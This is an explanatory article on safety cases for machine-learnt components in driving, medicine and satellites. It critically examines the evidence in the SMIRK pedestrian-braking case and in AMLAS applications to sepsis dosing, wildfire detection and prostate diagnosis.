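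Training for robustness makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0%. A wider version classifies 85.4% correctly but is provably robust on only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the first network and 14.3% for the wider one. The true share of robust answers is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which network is more robust.

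A safety case that cites a proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported verdicts from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, far more than any other, but made ten errors elsewhere. The team behind the transformer benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the organisers had little chance of detecting a false proof there. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer could run two independent verifiers.

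Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round. If the developers convert a model to a less precise format, as in the stop-sign example, a proof about the original does not automatically apply to the converted model.

Some recent work verifies larger models. *Veriphi* (2026) reports proofs for a 105.8-million-parameter model that plans logistics for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. The tool proved robustness to changes of 5% for four of ten sampled problems, taking 2.6 seconds per problem on average. Memory often limits the size of network that can be verified, because standard verifiers keep the whole network and its bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the network's weights across two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

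Proving that a detector finds every pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which more computing power would not provide. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that anyone who could write such a definition would probably not need a neural network.

### Confidence scores, explanations and run-time checks

If a detector's confidence scores are reliable, the car can slow down when the scores are low. Mahin and colleagues measure this reliability with the expected calibration error. They sort detections into bands by confidence and find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct detections in each band. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of detections in its band.

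For YOLO11m, this calibration error falls from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, while recall for pedestrians falls from 55% to 36%. Calibration appears to improve as the detector becomes more dangerous, because a missed pedestrian has no box and so no confidence score to include in the calculation. Calibration can therefore support claims about the detections a model reports, but it cannot show that the model detects enough of the objects present.

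The average calibration error can also be low when the boxes the car relies on are poorly calibrated. Suppose a detector outputs 10,000 boxes with confidence near zero, all wrong, and 500 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which only 60% are correct. The average error is then (500 / 10,500) × 0.3, or about 0.014, although the confidence of the 500 boxes is 0.3 too high. A safety case should give the error for each confidence band above the cut-off.

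Explanations of a model's output are weaker evidence. A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the heat maps for several missed signs highlight raindrops on the lens, the developers have a likely cause and can test the model on images taken through wet lenses. Burton warns that such introspective methods may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors, and uses them to support other analyses. In this example, the miss rate with wet lenses is the evidence for the claim, and the heat map is the reason the developers measured it.

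Run-time checks can use the surroundings as well as the model's own scores. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a check for self-parking cars that estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly. The estimate combines weather, lighting and speed with uncertainty about the model and its data, and is updated as the car drives. Engineers choose the conditions by tracing hazards back to their causes, and an algorithm refines the limits using simulated drives.

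Someone has to review the limits that such an algorithm learns, because they can contradict each other. In the published example, one rule places any speed above 43.79 km/h outside the permitted conditions. With the same lighting, visibility and sun angle, another rule permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if no more than 1.84 cm of rain falls per hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather is therefore permitted by one rule and excluded by the other.

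### Starting from a list of known weaknesses

All these techniques leave the developer to decide which weaknesses to look for. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, start from a list of what is known to go wrong. They define an AI safety concern as an underlying issue specific to AI that may harm a system's safety, such as inaccurate labels or data that change after deployment. AMLAS, by contrast, starts from the stages of development and does not presume particular weaknesses. The method has four steps:

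1. Experts in AI, safety and the application select the relevant concerns from published lists and add any others they know of.
2. They break each concern down into goals specific to the system.
3. For each goal, they write verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or does not.
4. They apply metrics and countermeasures at the appropriate stage of development until the system meets every requirement.

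A requirement does not have to include a measurement. If the concern is that the model was poorly chosen, the team could require a certain number of independent experts to approve the developers' reasons for choosing it. The team records everything in one table, so a safety engineer can list all the work due during data collection or find a concern that still has no evidence.

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the method with a driverless regional train from the research project safe.trAIn. They consider one component, a track detector that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Three concerns about it lead to eight goals and ten requirements.

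| Concern | Verifiable requirements |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | The labelling process follows quality guidelines |
| | The labellers pass a test on the guidelines |
| | People review more than x% of the labels |
| | Training on deliberately damaged labels changes performance by no more than a set limit |
| | People correct or remove images that an automatic check flags as suspect |
| Problems with synthetic data | Performance on real and synthetic images differs by no more than a set limit |
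| | Activity inside the network differs between real and synthetic images by no more than a set limit |
| Lack of robustness | Experts approve the argument that deliberate attacks are not relevant |
| | Performance reaches a threshold in each difficult condition, such as dust on the lens or bad weather |
| | Performance reaches a threshold on images from a search for unknown weaknesses |

These requirements are much more specific than a claim that the data are sufficient, but seven of the ten depend on a threshold that Schnitzer and colleagues leave open. They expect a team of experts to set the thresholds for each system and name this as a subject for further research. The method is therefore clearer about which evidence to collect than about how good that evidence has to be. Schnitzer and colleagues also report no test results for the track detector.

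Some of the requirements would be weak even with a number filled in. For example, reviewing 20% of the labels means little without the number of errors found, as with the stop-sign labels. If a random sample of 1,000 labels contained no errors, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of wrong labels.

The limit on the performance gap between real and synthetic images has a different flaw, because a detector that performs equally badly on both would pass. Developers can also measure the gap only where they have real images. They use synthetic images mainly for scenes they cannot photograph, such as accidents, and have to assume the gap is similar there.

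Schnitzer and colleagues suggest measuring performance by intersection over union, which gives every pixel the same weight. If the track covers 10,000 pixels, a detector that misses only the farthest 200 still scores 0.98. A train needs a long distance to stop, so those 200 pixels may matter most. A separate requirement for distant track would address this.

### Whether the list can be complete

Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and they ask users to add new concerns as they discover them. Published lists cover failures that researchers have already noticed or imagined, so a new type of model may fail in ways that no list includes.

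A developer could measure how well a list of concerns covers real failures. Suppose engineers investigate 300 failures, drawn at random from those that occur in use, and each one fits a concern on the list. The 3/n rule then gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of failures have an unlisted cause, as long as the model and its surroundings stay the same. The engineers would need a way to notice failures, and 300 failures of a train are far too many to wait for, so they would have to rely on simulations or trial runs with a driver.

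Vague entries would also make such a result easy to achieve. Almost any missed track fits "lack of robustness", so a short list of broad concerns can look complete but give little guidance. The serious gaps arise when the team breaks a concern down into conditions. For example, a team that lists fog, rain and dust may forget leaves on the rails. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that the conditions are complete, and that information can be lost when a team divides a concern into goals.

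Their remedy is to search for unknown weaknesses, with the goal of showing that there are none. But a search can only show that a certain amount of effort found none. The safety case should therefore describe who searched, for how long and with which methods, and ideally whether the same search found weaknesses that someone had planted.

The method aims to demonstrate the absence of each concern, which is also too strong a goal for some of them. One concern is a lack of explainability, which every large neural network has, so the developer can only argue that other measures keep the effects under control.

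Schnitzer and colleagues note that dealing with every concern does not yield an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm, and they regard their method as one part of a larger safety case. Measuring the failure rate directly can provide that estimate, which also includes failures from unlisted causes. If the measured rate is much higher than the known weaknesses can explain, the list of weaknesses is probably missing something important.

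## A complete safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

Few developers publish both a system and its safety evidence, so outsiders can rarely compare a component's failure rate with its known weaknesses. SMIRK, an experimental driver-assistance system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian, is an exception. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* contains a safety case for the system's machine-learnt component. Borg and colleagues, who work at Swedish companies and research institutes, produced all 34 artefacts of the 2021 version of AMLAS. They believe theirs is the first complete application published by anyone independent of the York team, although York gave them a workshop.

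SMIRK works only in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. RISE, the research institute that publishes the code, forbids its use in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces and assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262.

### Two hazards and a system that prefers not to brake

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar tracks an object. If the car would hit it in less than four seconds, the software fetches the latest camera image.
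2. A pedestrian detector, a small version of YOLO with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the object resembles the training images.
4. A set of rules excludes physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes with full force.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture (here into 1,024 numbers) and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs pictures similar to its training data well, so a large error suggests that the input is unlike that data, or out-of-distribution. If the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK permanently rejects the object, and the car will not brake for it regardless of what later images contain.

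At a hazard workshop, the team identified two ways the component could cause harm. It could miss a pedestrian, or it could make the car brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking is somewhat less severe, but the driver cannot counteract it. This reasoning supports a system that does not brake when in doubt. But it depends on drivers watching the road as closely with SMIRK as without it, and the safety case contains no evidence that they do.

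### From the hazards to measurable requirements

The system's one safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements for the component. The "if" becomes a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below four seconds. The "only if" becomes a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

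The second translation is imperfect because a real pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes may not resemble the training data either. The GSN argument is also weak here. The evidence directly beneath the ghost-braking claim is the design of the "safety cage", the team's name for the anomaly detector and the rules around it. The design doesn't show how well the cage works, so a reader has to look for the test results elsewhere in the case.

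Six performance requirements supply the numbers. The component must:

- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%
- miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres
- produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres
- miss a pedestrian in at most one of five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences
- locate pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position
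- process at least ten images a second

The 80-metre distance fits the rest of the design, since a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The team also checked the four-second limit against braking distances at different speeds.

The figure of 93% has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues adapted most of the requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), where Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues wrote them for a pedestrian detector at crossings. But they took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, and checked in a feasibility study, and later in system tests, that it worked for SMIRK. These checks show that a developer can reach 93%, but not that the remaining 7% is an acceptable risk. To show that, the team would have had to start from the harm that misses cause. A single missed image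 delays braking by only a tenth of a second, or about two metres at 70 km/h, so the requirement on five consecutive images is more closely related to the hazard than the 93% is.

Four further requirements concern robustness. The first draft omitted two of them, which require the component to identify pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance. Reviewers found the gap during a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which each person examines the document alone before the group compares findings. The inspection record is evidence that the requirements are valid, and it is better evidence than a signature because it shows what the reviewers changed.

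### Eight pedestrians on an empty road

The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, the team wrote 20 data requirements under the four headings that AMLAS uses. In the completeness requirements, they replaced the word "sufficient" with ranges. For example, the images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. A reviewer can check that with a histogram, though the team still didn't specify how many images each distance needs.

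The simulator offers eight human figures, and each of them acts out the same 616 scenarios:

| Movement | Variations | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 2 directions × 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances | 560 |
| Walking or running along the road | 2 directions × 4 speeds × 7 positions across the road | 56 |

This makes 8 × 616 = 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians. Another 100 show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road, as examples of objects the car should not brake for. The simulator can identify which pixels belong to each figure, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

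One requirement is that the data include people at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues conclude that the data meet it because the bounding boxes have many different shapes, which indicates varied arm and leg movements. But the slowest pedestrian in the scenarios walks at one metre a second, and the verification results count every image from the pedestrian scenarios as either walking or running, so none shows a person standing still. They themselves mention that a stationary person on the road is a difficult case for some detection systems.

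They divided the data by figure, so that no figure appears in more than one set:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

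This split is demanding because it keeps nearly identical pictures out of the development and verification sets, which a random split would not have done, since the scenery hardly varies. However, this split also means that the model learns from only three adults. The full collection includes every type of pedestrian in the domain, as the data requirements specify, but the development data contain no children or road workers.

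The team trained the pedestrian detector from scratch in ten passes through about 80% of the development data. They used the rest, 27,843 images, to choose a confidence cut-off of 0.448, which gave false positives in about 0.1% of those images. About 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and only 0.23% contain a cylinder.

### Results on 208,884 images

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had no part in developing the model, led the independent verification. The verification data consist of 208,884 images, of which 202,712 show a pedestrian. These are the results for the first four performance requirements:

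| Measure | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives per image within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

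Without the anomaly detector, the pedestrian detector exceeds the limit on false positives, so SMIRK needs both. The largest error in position was 12.8 centimetres, well below the limit of 50. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all the requirements.

That conclusion does not hold for the requirement on five consecutive images. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report applies a limit of 3%, so the measured 2.3% passes the test without meeting the requirement. The pedestrian detector alone would meet either limit. One of the two limits may be a mistake, but a safety case has to include the correct limit and the reason for it.

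The misses also come in clusters. Two or more occur in 2.3% of sequences, compared with about 0.4% expected if misses were independent and occurred at the same rate.

All the additional misses are within 50 metres of the car. The anomaly detector rejected 2,762 correct detections overall, and the numbers of misses within 50 metres and within 80 metres both rise by that amount. Only 61 of the rejected detections were of people at the edge of the image, so nearly all the others were in full view. A car travelling at less than 45 km/h is within 50 metres of a stationary pedestrian when the four-second limit triggers the check, so SMIRK has to decide whether to brake at these distances.

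### Whom the anomaly detector rejects

The results by type of pedestrian show that the additional misses are very unevenly distributed.

| Pedestrian | Images | Missed by pedestrian detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Females | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

"Males" here almost certainly means one figure, the road worker. The three groups add up to all 202,712 images with a pedestrian, and the data split leaves the road worker as the only adult man in the verification set. Borg and colleagues do not state this, so it is an inference from their tables. If it is right, the results suggest that the anomaly detector mistakes a road worker for a foreign object far more often than it does a woman in business clothes, perhaps because his clothes differ from those of the three adults in the development data.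 The results would then be weak evidence about men in general.

The published results also allow an estimate of the miss rate for the road worker within 50 metres. They give 28,964 close images of the child. The man and the woman act out the same scenarios, which leaves about 29,000 close images for each of them. The anomaly detector rejected the road worker in 2,546 of his, or about 9%. The limit for all pedestrians together is 7%, so SMIRK would probably fail if the team applied that limit to road workers separately. The requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance is a reason to do so.

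Borg and colleagues instead single out children as the most troublesome group. In 4,035 of the 4,329 images where the component misses a child, the child is more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. Within 80 metres, the component misses the child in 294 images and the road worker in at least 2,546. SMIRK's erroneous behaviour log includes children, partly hidden pedestrians and the anomaly detector's poor performance at very short range, but not road workers.

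The miss rate per image understates the problem because rejection is permanent. After one rejection, SMIRK can no longer brake for the road worker unless it has already started. His 2,546 rejections come from 616 scenarios. If each affected scenario had ten rejected images, 255 scenarios (41%) would be affected. If each had more, fewer scenarios would be affected. A developer would need to report the share of encounters with at least one rejection, which the published results don't include.

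Borg and colleagues could add the road worker to the development data, but they would then need a new pedestrian figure for verification, and the simulator has only eight. The independent verification covers only three figures, however many images they render.

### What the percentages count

A false positive in the model's test results need not lead to ghost braking. The team counts a detection as false if its box overlaps the true box with an IoU below 0.5. In one of their examples, the true box is much larger than the predicted one, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian lies far below the visible arm. In another, the predicted box is too large. The model has found a real person in both images, and the car should brake if it is about to hit that person. Most of the 533 false positives left after the anomaly detector are of this kind. The child accounts for 512 of the 533, nearly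 always at more than 80 metres, where the figure covers only a few pixels.

Ghost braking can occur when the pedestrian detector mistakes a cube or a pyramid for a person. The false positive rate is 0.21% per image, but hardly any of the images contain a shape. Excluding the pedestrian scenarios leaves exactly 1,000 images, all from scenarios with shapes, and about 456 false positives. Assuming at most one false positive per image, the detector mistook a shape for a person in almost half of these images. The same calculation for the spheres and cones in the internal test data gives 688 false positives in 1,000 images.

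The anomaly detector rejected all of these shapes, a strong result for the objects in the test. But whether it does more good than harm depends on how often a car meets each kind of object. The verification data contain 68 images of the road worker for every image from a scenario with a shape. On a road with many traffic cones and few road workers, the detector's benefit might easily justify its additional misses, while at roadworks it could be dangerous. A limit on false positives per image cannot show whether the detector is safe to use on a given road, because the developers can lower the rate by adding more images of pedestrians.

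The true-positive rate has a similar flaw. To check the 93% requirement, Borg and colleagues divide the number of correct detections by all the images within 80 metres, including those without a pedestrian:

151,976 / 158,066 = 96.1%

Recall would include only the images that show one:

151,976 / (151,976 + 210) = 99.9%

With the anomaly detector, recall is 98.0%, not the reported 94.4%, because the reported figure's denominator includes images without a pedestrian. The error makes SMIRK look worse than it is and makes the requirement meaningless. A perfect detector would score 96.3% on this data, and it would fail the requirement if someone added 6,000 pictures of an empty road. The 99.4% reported for children uses only images with a pedestrian, so readers cannot compare it with the 94.4%. For misses within 50 metres, the same error slightly favours SMIRK, since the reported 3.2% should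 be 3.4%.

### Tests of the whole system

A test on single images cannot show whether the car stops in time, so the team also ran SMIRK in the simulator with the car moving. They varied the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car, which gives 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 of these by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once. The idea is that many faults depend on only one or two conditions, such as a running child, rather than a particular combination of all six.

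SMIRK started to brake in all 25 scenarios, at the first image in which the time to collision was below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed from 16 to 15.99 metres a second (58 km/h) before hitting them. Both count as passes, because the requirement is to start braking and to reduce the speed if a collision is inevitable.

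The second collision needs more explanation. If the car had braked as hard as it did in the first collision, it would have slowed to about 12 metres a second. The test report records an immediate decision to brake, so either the brakes responded late or the scenario differed from its description.

The 25 scenarios also cannot cover every pair of appearance and direction, because six appearances and five directions form 30 pairs and each scenario can cover only one. The published list covers 21. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in the collision at 58 km/h. Nobody tested a child or a road worker moving in that direction.

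In another 13 scenarios, chosen from 324 combinations, a shape crossed in front of the car, and SMIRK never braked. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% to the numerical values, and SMIRK succeeded again. Four of the original pedestrian scenarios involve the road worker, so he appears in eight runs. If the anomaly detector rejects him in 9% of close images, it would accept him in the first image of all eight runs about half the time. The system tests therefore don't contradict the weakness in the verification results.

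Unlike the verification, these tests were not independently assessed. The first three authors, who belong to the two organisations that developed the model, decided that the system had met its two main requirements. This probably made no difference, because the runs were so few and the outcomes so clear, but an independent assessor might have asked about the missing pairs.

### Lessons from the project

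Borg and colleagues found that even this small domain leads to a large safety case. One of their main lessons is that a simulator provides poor negative examples (pictures of things that are not pedestrians). Real driving footage is full of bins, signs, animals and shadows, while the simulated road contains only what someone has put there. The model did not learn to distinguish people from simple shapes until the developers added images of cylinders. In their view, how to specify negative examples for synthetic data is an open question.

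The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what the test measures mean. Newcomers struggled with the idea that a detected pedestrian can count as a false positive, and the team recommends internal training on this. The confusion over denominators suggests that the training is needed and should include the people who write the requirements.

YOLO's default score for choosing between models gives 90% of the weight to the average precision over ten IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95, and 10% to the average precision at 0.5. This favors models that draw very accurate boxes. The team used only the value at 0.5, which is easier to interpret and more relevant to braking, since a loose box around a pedestrian is enough. They point out that a developer could also build fairness into the score. To do this with the rejection rate for each figure, they would have needed more figures in the development data.

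The developers faced a similar choice with the anomaly detector. When they gave it the whole image, it detected nightfall and heavy fog but not the shapes, which were too small to affect its output. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard format, and it could reject the shapes. With this change, SMIRK may no longer be able to detect that the car has left its operational design domain. The anomaly detector performs badly at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

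The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the project. In response, the team removed most of the record of which partner did what. This is understandable, but it weakens a safety case because an assessor wants to know who carried out each activity and whether they were competent and independent.

### What the case can support, and later work

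Borg and colleagues expect that the requirements would carry over to a real car, while the work on data and deployment would change the most. One reason is that all the pedestrians have the same simulated radar signature and all the shapes share a much simpler one, so realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. The team also found in earlier work that very similar tests can give considerably different results in two simulators. The camera car stands still throughout the training and verification data, and SMIRK is written in Python, which they consider unsuitable for safety-critical software in a vehicle.

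AI Sweden hosts the images, and its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes the argument and its 34 artefacts as proof that the component has achieved its safety goals. That claim is too strong, given the requirement on consecutive images and the results for the road worker. Readers can find these problems only because the team published such detailed counts, although the case would have looked more convincing if it had reported only the final percentages and the word "passed".

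The material is still not open to everyone. Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) say in *SMIRK*, a companion paper on the software, that all the training data are publicly available. But according to AI Sweden, its partners have access to the images under a licence that excludes commercial use.

Later studies have used the images more than the safety argument. *Comparing Optical Flow and Deep Learning* (Bouraffa, Kjellberg Carlson and colleagues, 2024) used the images to tune two methods for finding pedestrian crossings in video, then applied the methods to 84 real scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists. This is a sensible use of synthetic data, because the real recordings provide a check on whatever the simulator leaves out.

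Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *PCICF*, address the limit of one pedestrian per scene. They consider the original data too unrepresentative of city crossings, and add 104 sequences with up to three people from each side. They use the new collection, MoreSMIRK, as a dictionary of crossing patterns, in which they look up real crossings from a data set of more than 150 annotated videos. In research on argument patterns, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites the SMIRK case. Borg and colleagues had hoped that others would also extend SMIRK's operational design domain and study which evidence remains valid. The road worker would be a good place to start, since a new anomaly detector would require new verification results and system tests, while much of the evidence about the requirements and images could stay the same.

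## Evidence from deployment in hospitals, satellites and vehicles

SMIRK has only run in a simulator. Before a component is deployed, its developers can only make assumptions about the hardware, inputs and people it will encounter in real use. Under AMLAS, they should therefore log these assumptions and repeat the verification tests on the device that will run the model. Deployment evidence also includes monitors that detect use outside the intended conditions, and a planned response to each alarm.

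Tests on the device are the easiest of these to do well. If developers run the original and the compressed stop-sign detector on the same frames, they can bound the effect of the compression:

miss rate after ≤ miss rate before + share of correct detections lost

If the compressed version keeps all 3,000 of the original's independent detections, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the added miss rate. This doesn't require labelled frames, provided that few of the original detections are false positives.

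Monitoring is harder. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Online monitoring checks the running component against its safety requirements and triggers the planned response. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings, such as a redesigned road sign, that make the requirements out of date. A monitor also needs its own tests because it can make errors. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, often rejected a road worker.

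Hospitals widely deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for severe infections, before such evidence existed. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in independent validation, the model caught 33% of cases and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

Paterson and colleagues cite three applications of AMLAS outside the car industry. One team used only past patient records, another got as far as a simulation with flight-like hardware, and the third studied a product in clinical use.

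### Drug doses for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are hard to determine. Every four hours, the AI Clinician assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses of both treatments. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions lead to a reward, in this case the patient's survival for 90 days. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they used the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

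In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to this model. Experts disagree about the best treatment, and no simulator was good enough for exploring dangerous doses, so the team defined four hazardous scenarios from clinical opinion and the literature.

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Share in which doctors took the unsafe decision |
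|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the original model recommended 20,079. The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a value they found by trial and error. The new model recommended 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made.

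That is an improvement, but most of the hazard remains. Each scenario is a simple rule about recorded measurements and a dose, so ordinary software around the model could block any recommendation that matches one or ask a doctor to confirm it. The counts also come from the training data, so they don't show what the model would recommend for new patients.

The labels are also uncertain, because some decisions labelled unsafe were probably right. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. The retrained model recommends more low doses of vasopressors, and a needless low dose would not count as unsafe under any of the four scenarios.

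Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining did not harm performance. Their estimate of the model's value fell from 99.5 to 90 (the doctors' was 0), but the second score includes the new penalties. They would have to score both models with the original reward to find out whether performance suffered.

The study did not cover deployment testing, which the team wanted to do only after further validation on past records. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective.

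### Wildfire alerts from orbit

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) describe a system of eight small satellites that look for fires in Oregon. A full image takes too long to send to the ground, so a neural network on board marks the burning pixels and the satellite sends a short text alert.

The two hazards are a missed fire and a false alert that draws firefighters away from a real fire. The network must find 95% of fires above a set intensity, locate them within six pixels (180 metres), and raise at most 52 false alerts a month. The team took the limits on missed fires and false alerts from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire-alert service. But FIRMS raises about 52 false alerts a month across the whole United States, among some 5,000 detections, so a limit for Oregon alone should be much lower.

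In the developers' own test on 1,000 image tiles, the network missed fires in eight tiles and produced no false positives. However, the team counted a false positive only if the overlap score for the non-fire area fell below 0.99. In a tile of 48 by 48 pixels without a fire, the network could therefore mark 23 pixels as burning without this counting as a false positive. Those pixels cover two hectares, more than twice the size at which the team calls a fire large.

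The independent verification, which used images collected by people from another organisation, revealed much more. The images covered five types of land, including New Zealand rainforest, Canadian prairie and greater Tokyo. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections. A plausible cause is that intense urban heat was labelled as fire in the training data, a risk the developers had noted earlier. Hawkins and colleagues then recorded urban areas as a limit on use. This limit has no effect unless someone builds it into the system, for example with a map that suppresses urban alerts. Firefighters would then need another source of warnings for urban areas, where a fire threatens the most people.

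The satellites had not flown when the team wrote the safety case. The team ran the network on representative hardware in a simulation with real images of Oregon for deployment evidence. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* likewise describes the result as a demonstration system tested in a mission simulator.

The team had difficulty establishing the right answers. They wanted to compare the alerts with FIRMS, but the FIRMS satellites had passed at different times, and fires move. They therefore inspected the images by eye and applied three standards to the ambiguous pixels.

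| Standard | Missed fires | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network made 921 detections, so it meets the 95% requirement under all three standards. Under the critical standard it gave 96 false alerts, almost twice the limit of 52, though Hawkins and colleagues say it misses the limit "marginally". The comparison is also unsound, because the 96 come from simulated passes and the 52 from a month of operation. As a share of detections, false alerts are about 1% for FIRMS, 3% for the network under the moderate standard and 10% for the network under the critical one.

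Operators could eventually obtain better evidence than a car maker can. They can check each alert on the ground against other sources, and someone will usually have a record of a fire that the network missed. The system's design includes such checks, although not in real time.

### Prostate biopsies in three hospitals

Paige Prostate Suite examines digital images of prostate tissue and helps pathologists find and grade cancer. It already had regulatory approval when three NHS hospital trusts in England introduced it in the Articulate Pro study. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses its use at one of the trusts. Paterson and colleagues list this work as an application of AMLAS, but Jia and colleagues mention AMLAS only as related work on development. Their own method starts from the hospital's workflow. For each flow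 of information, they ask what would happen if it were missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Change since development |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | None |
| It reports cancer on a benign slide | Low | Significant | None |
| It finds cancer but highlights a benign spot | Low | Negligible | Lower risk |
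| Its map of suspicious tissue shows only part of the tumour | Low | Minor | More specific hazard |
| The map also includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | More specific hazard |
| The map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | More specific hazard |
| Its cancer grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | More specific hazard |
| The output arrives late | Low | Negligible | None |

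Jia and colleagues' comparison shows that the developers had already listed false grading or measurement of cancer as one general hazard, which the team later divided into four. This supports a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that deployment revealed new hazards nobody could have identified during development. The division is still useful, because a pathologist can watch for a map that shows only part of a tumour, while a warning about "false measurement" gives little guidance.

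A cause specific to the hospital supports their view better. The hospital did not allow the software to see patients' identities, so other programs remove them and match the results to patients afterwards. This step can assign a slide to the wrong patient, so the hospital's IT staff added a unique link for each patient as a safeguard. The other two trusts connected the software differently, and one uploads its images in a daily batch, so each needs its own analysis.

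In an earlier study, a pathologist had correctly diagnosed cancer but changed the diagnosis to benign after the software highlighted a benign spot. The developers later added the tissue map, which shows all suspicious areas, so Jia and colleagues lowered their estimate of the risk. In one real case, the software highlighted benign tissue, but the map included the tumour, which was 0.6 millimetres long. However, the same model produces the spot and the map, so one error could affect both. This safeguard fails if the map shows only benign tissue, which is the sixth hazard in the table.

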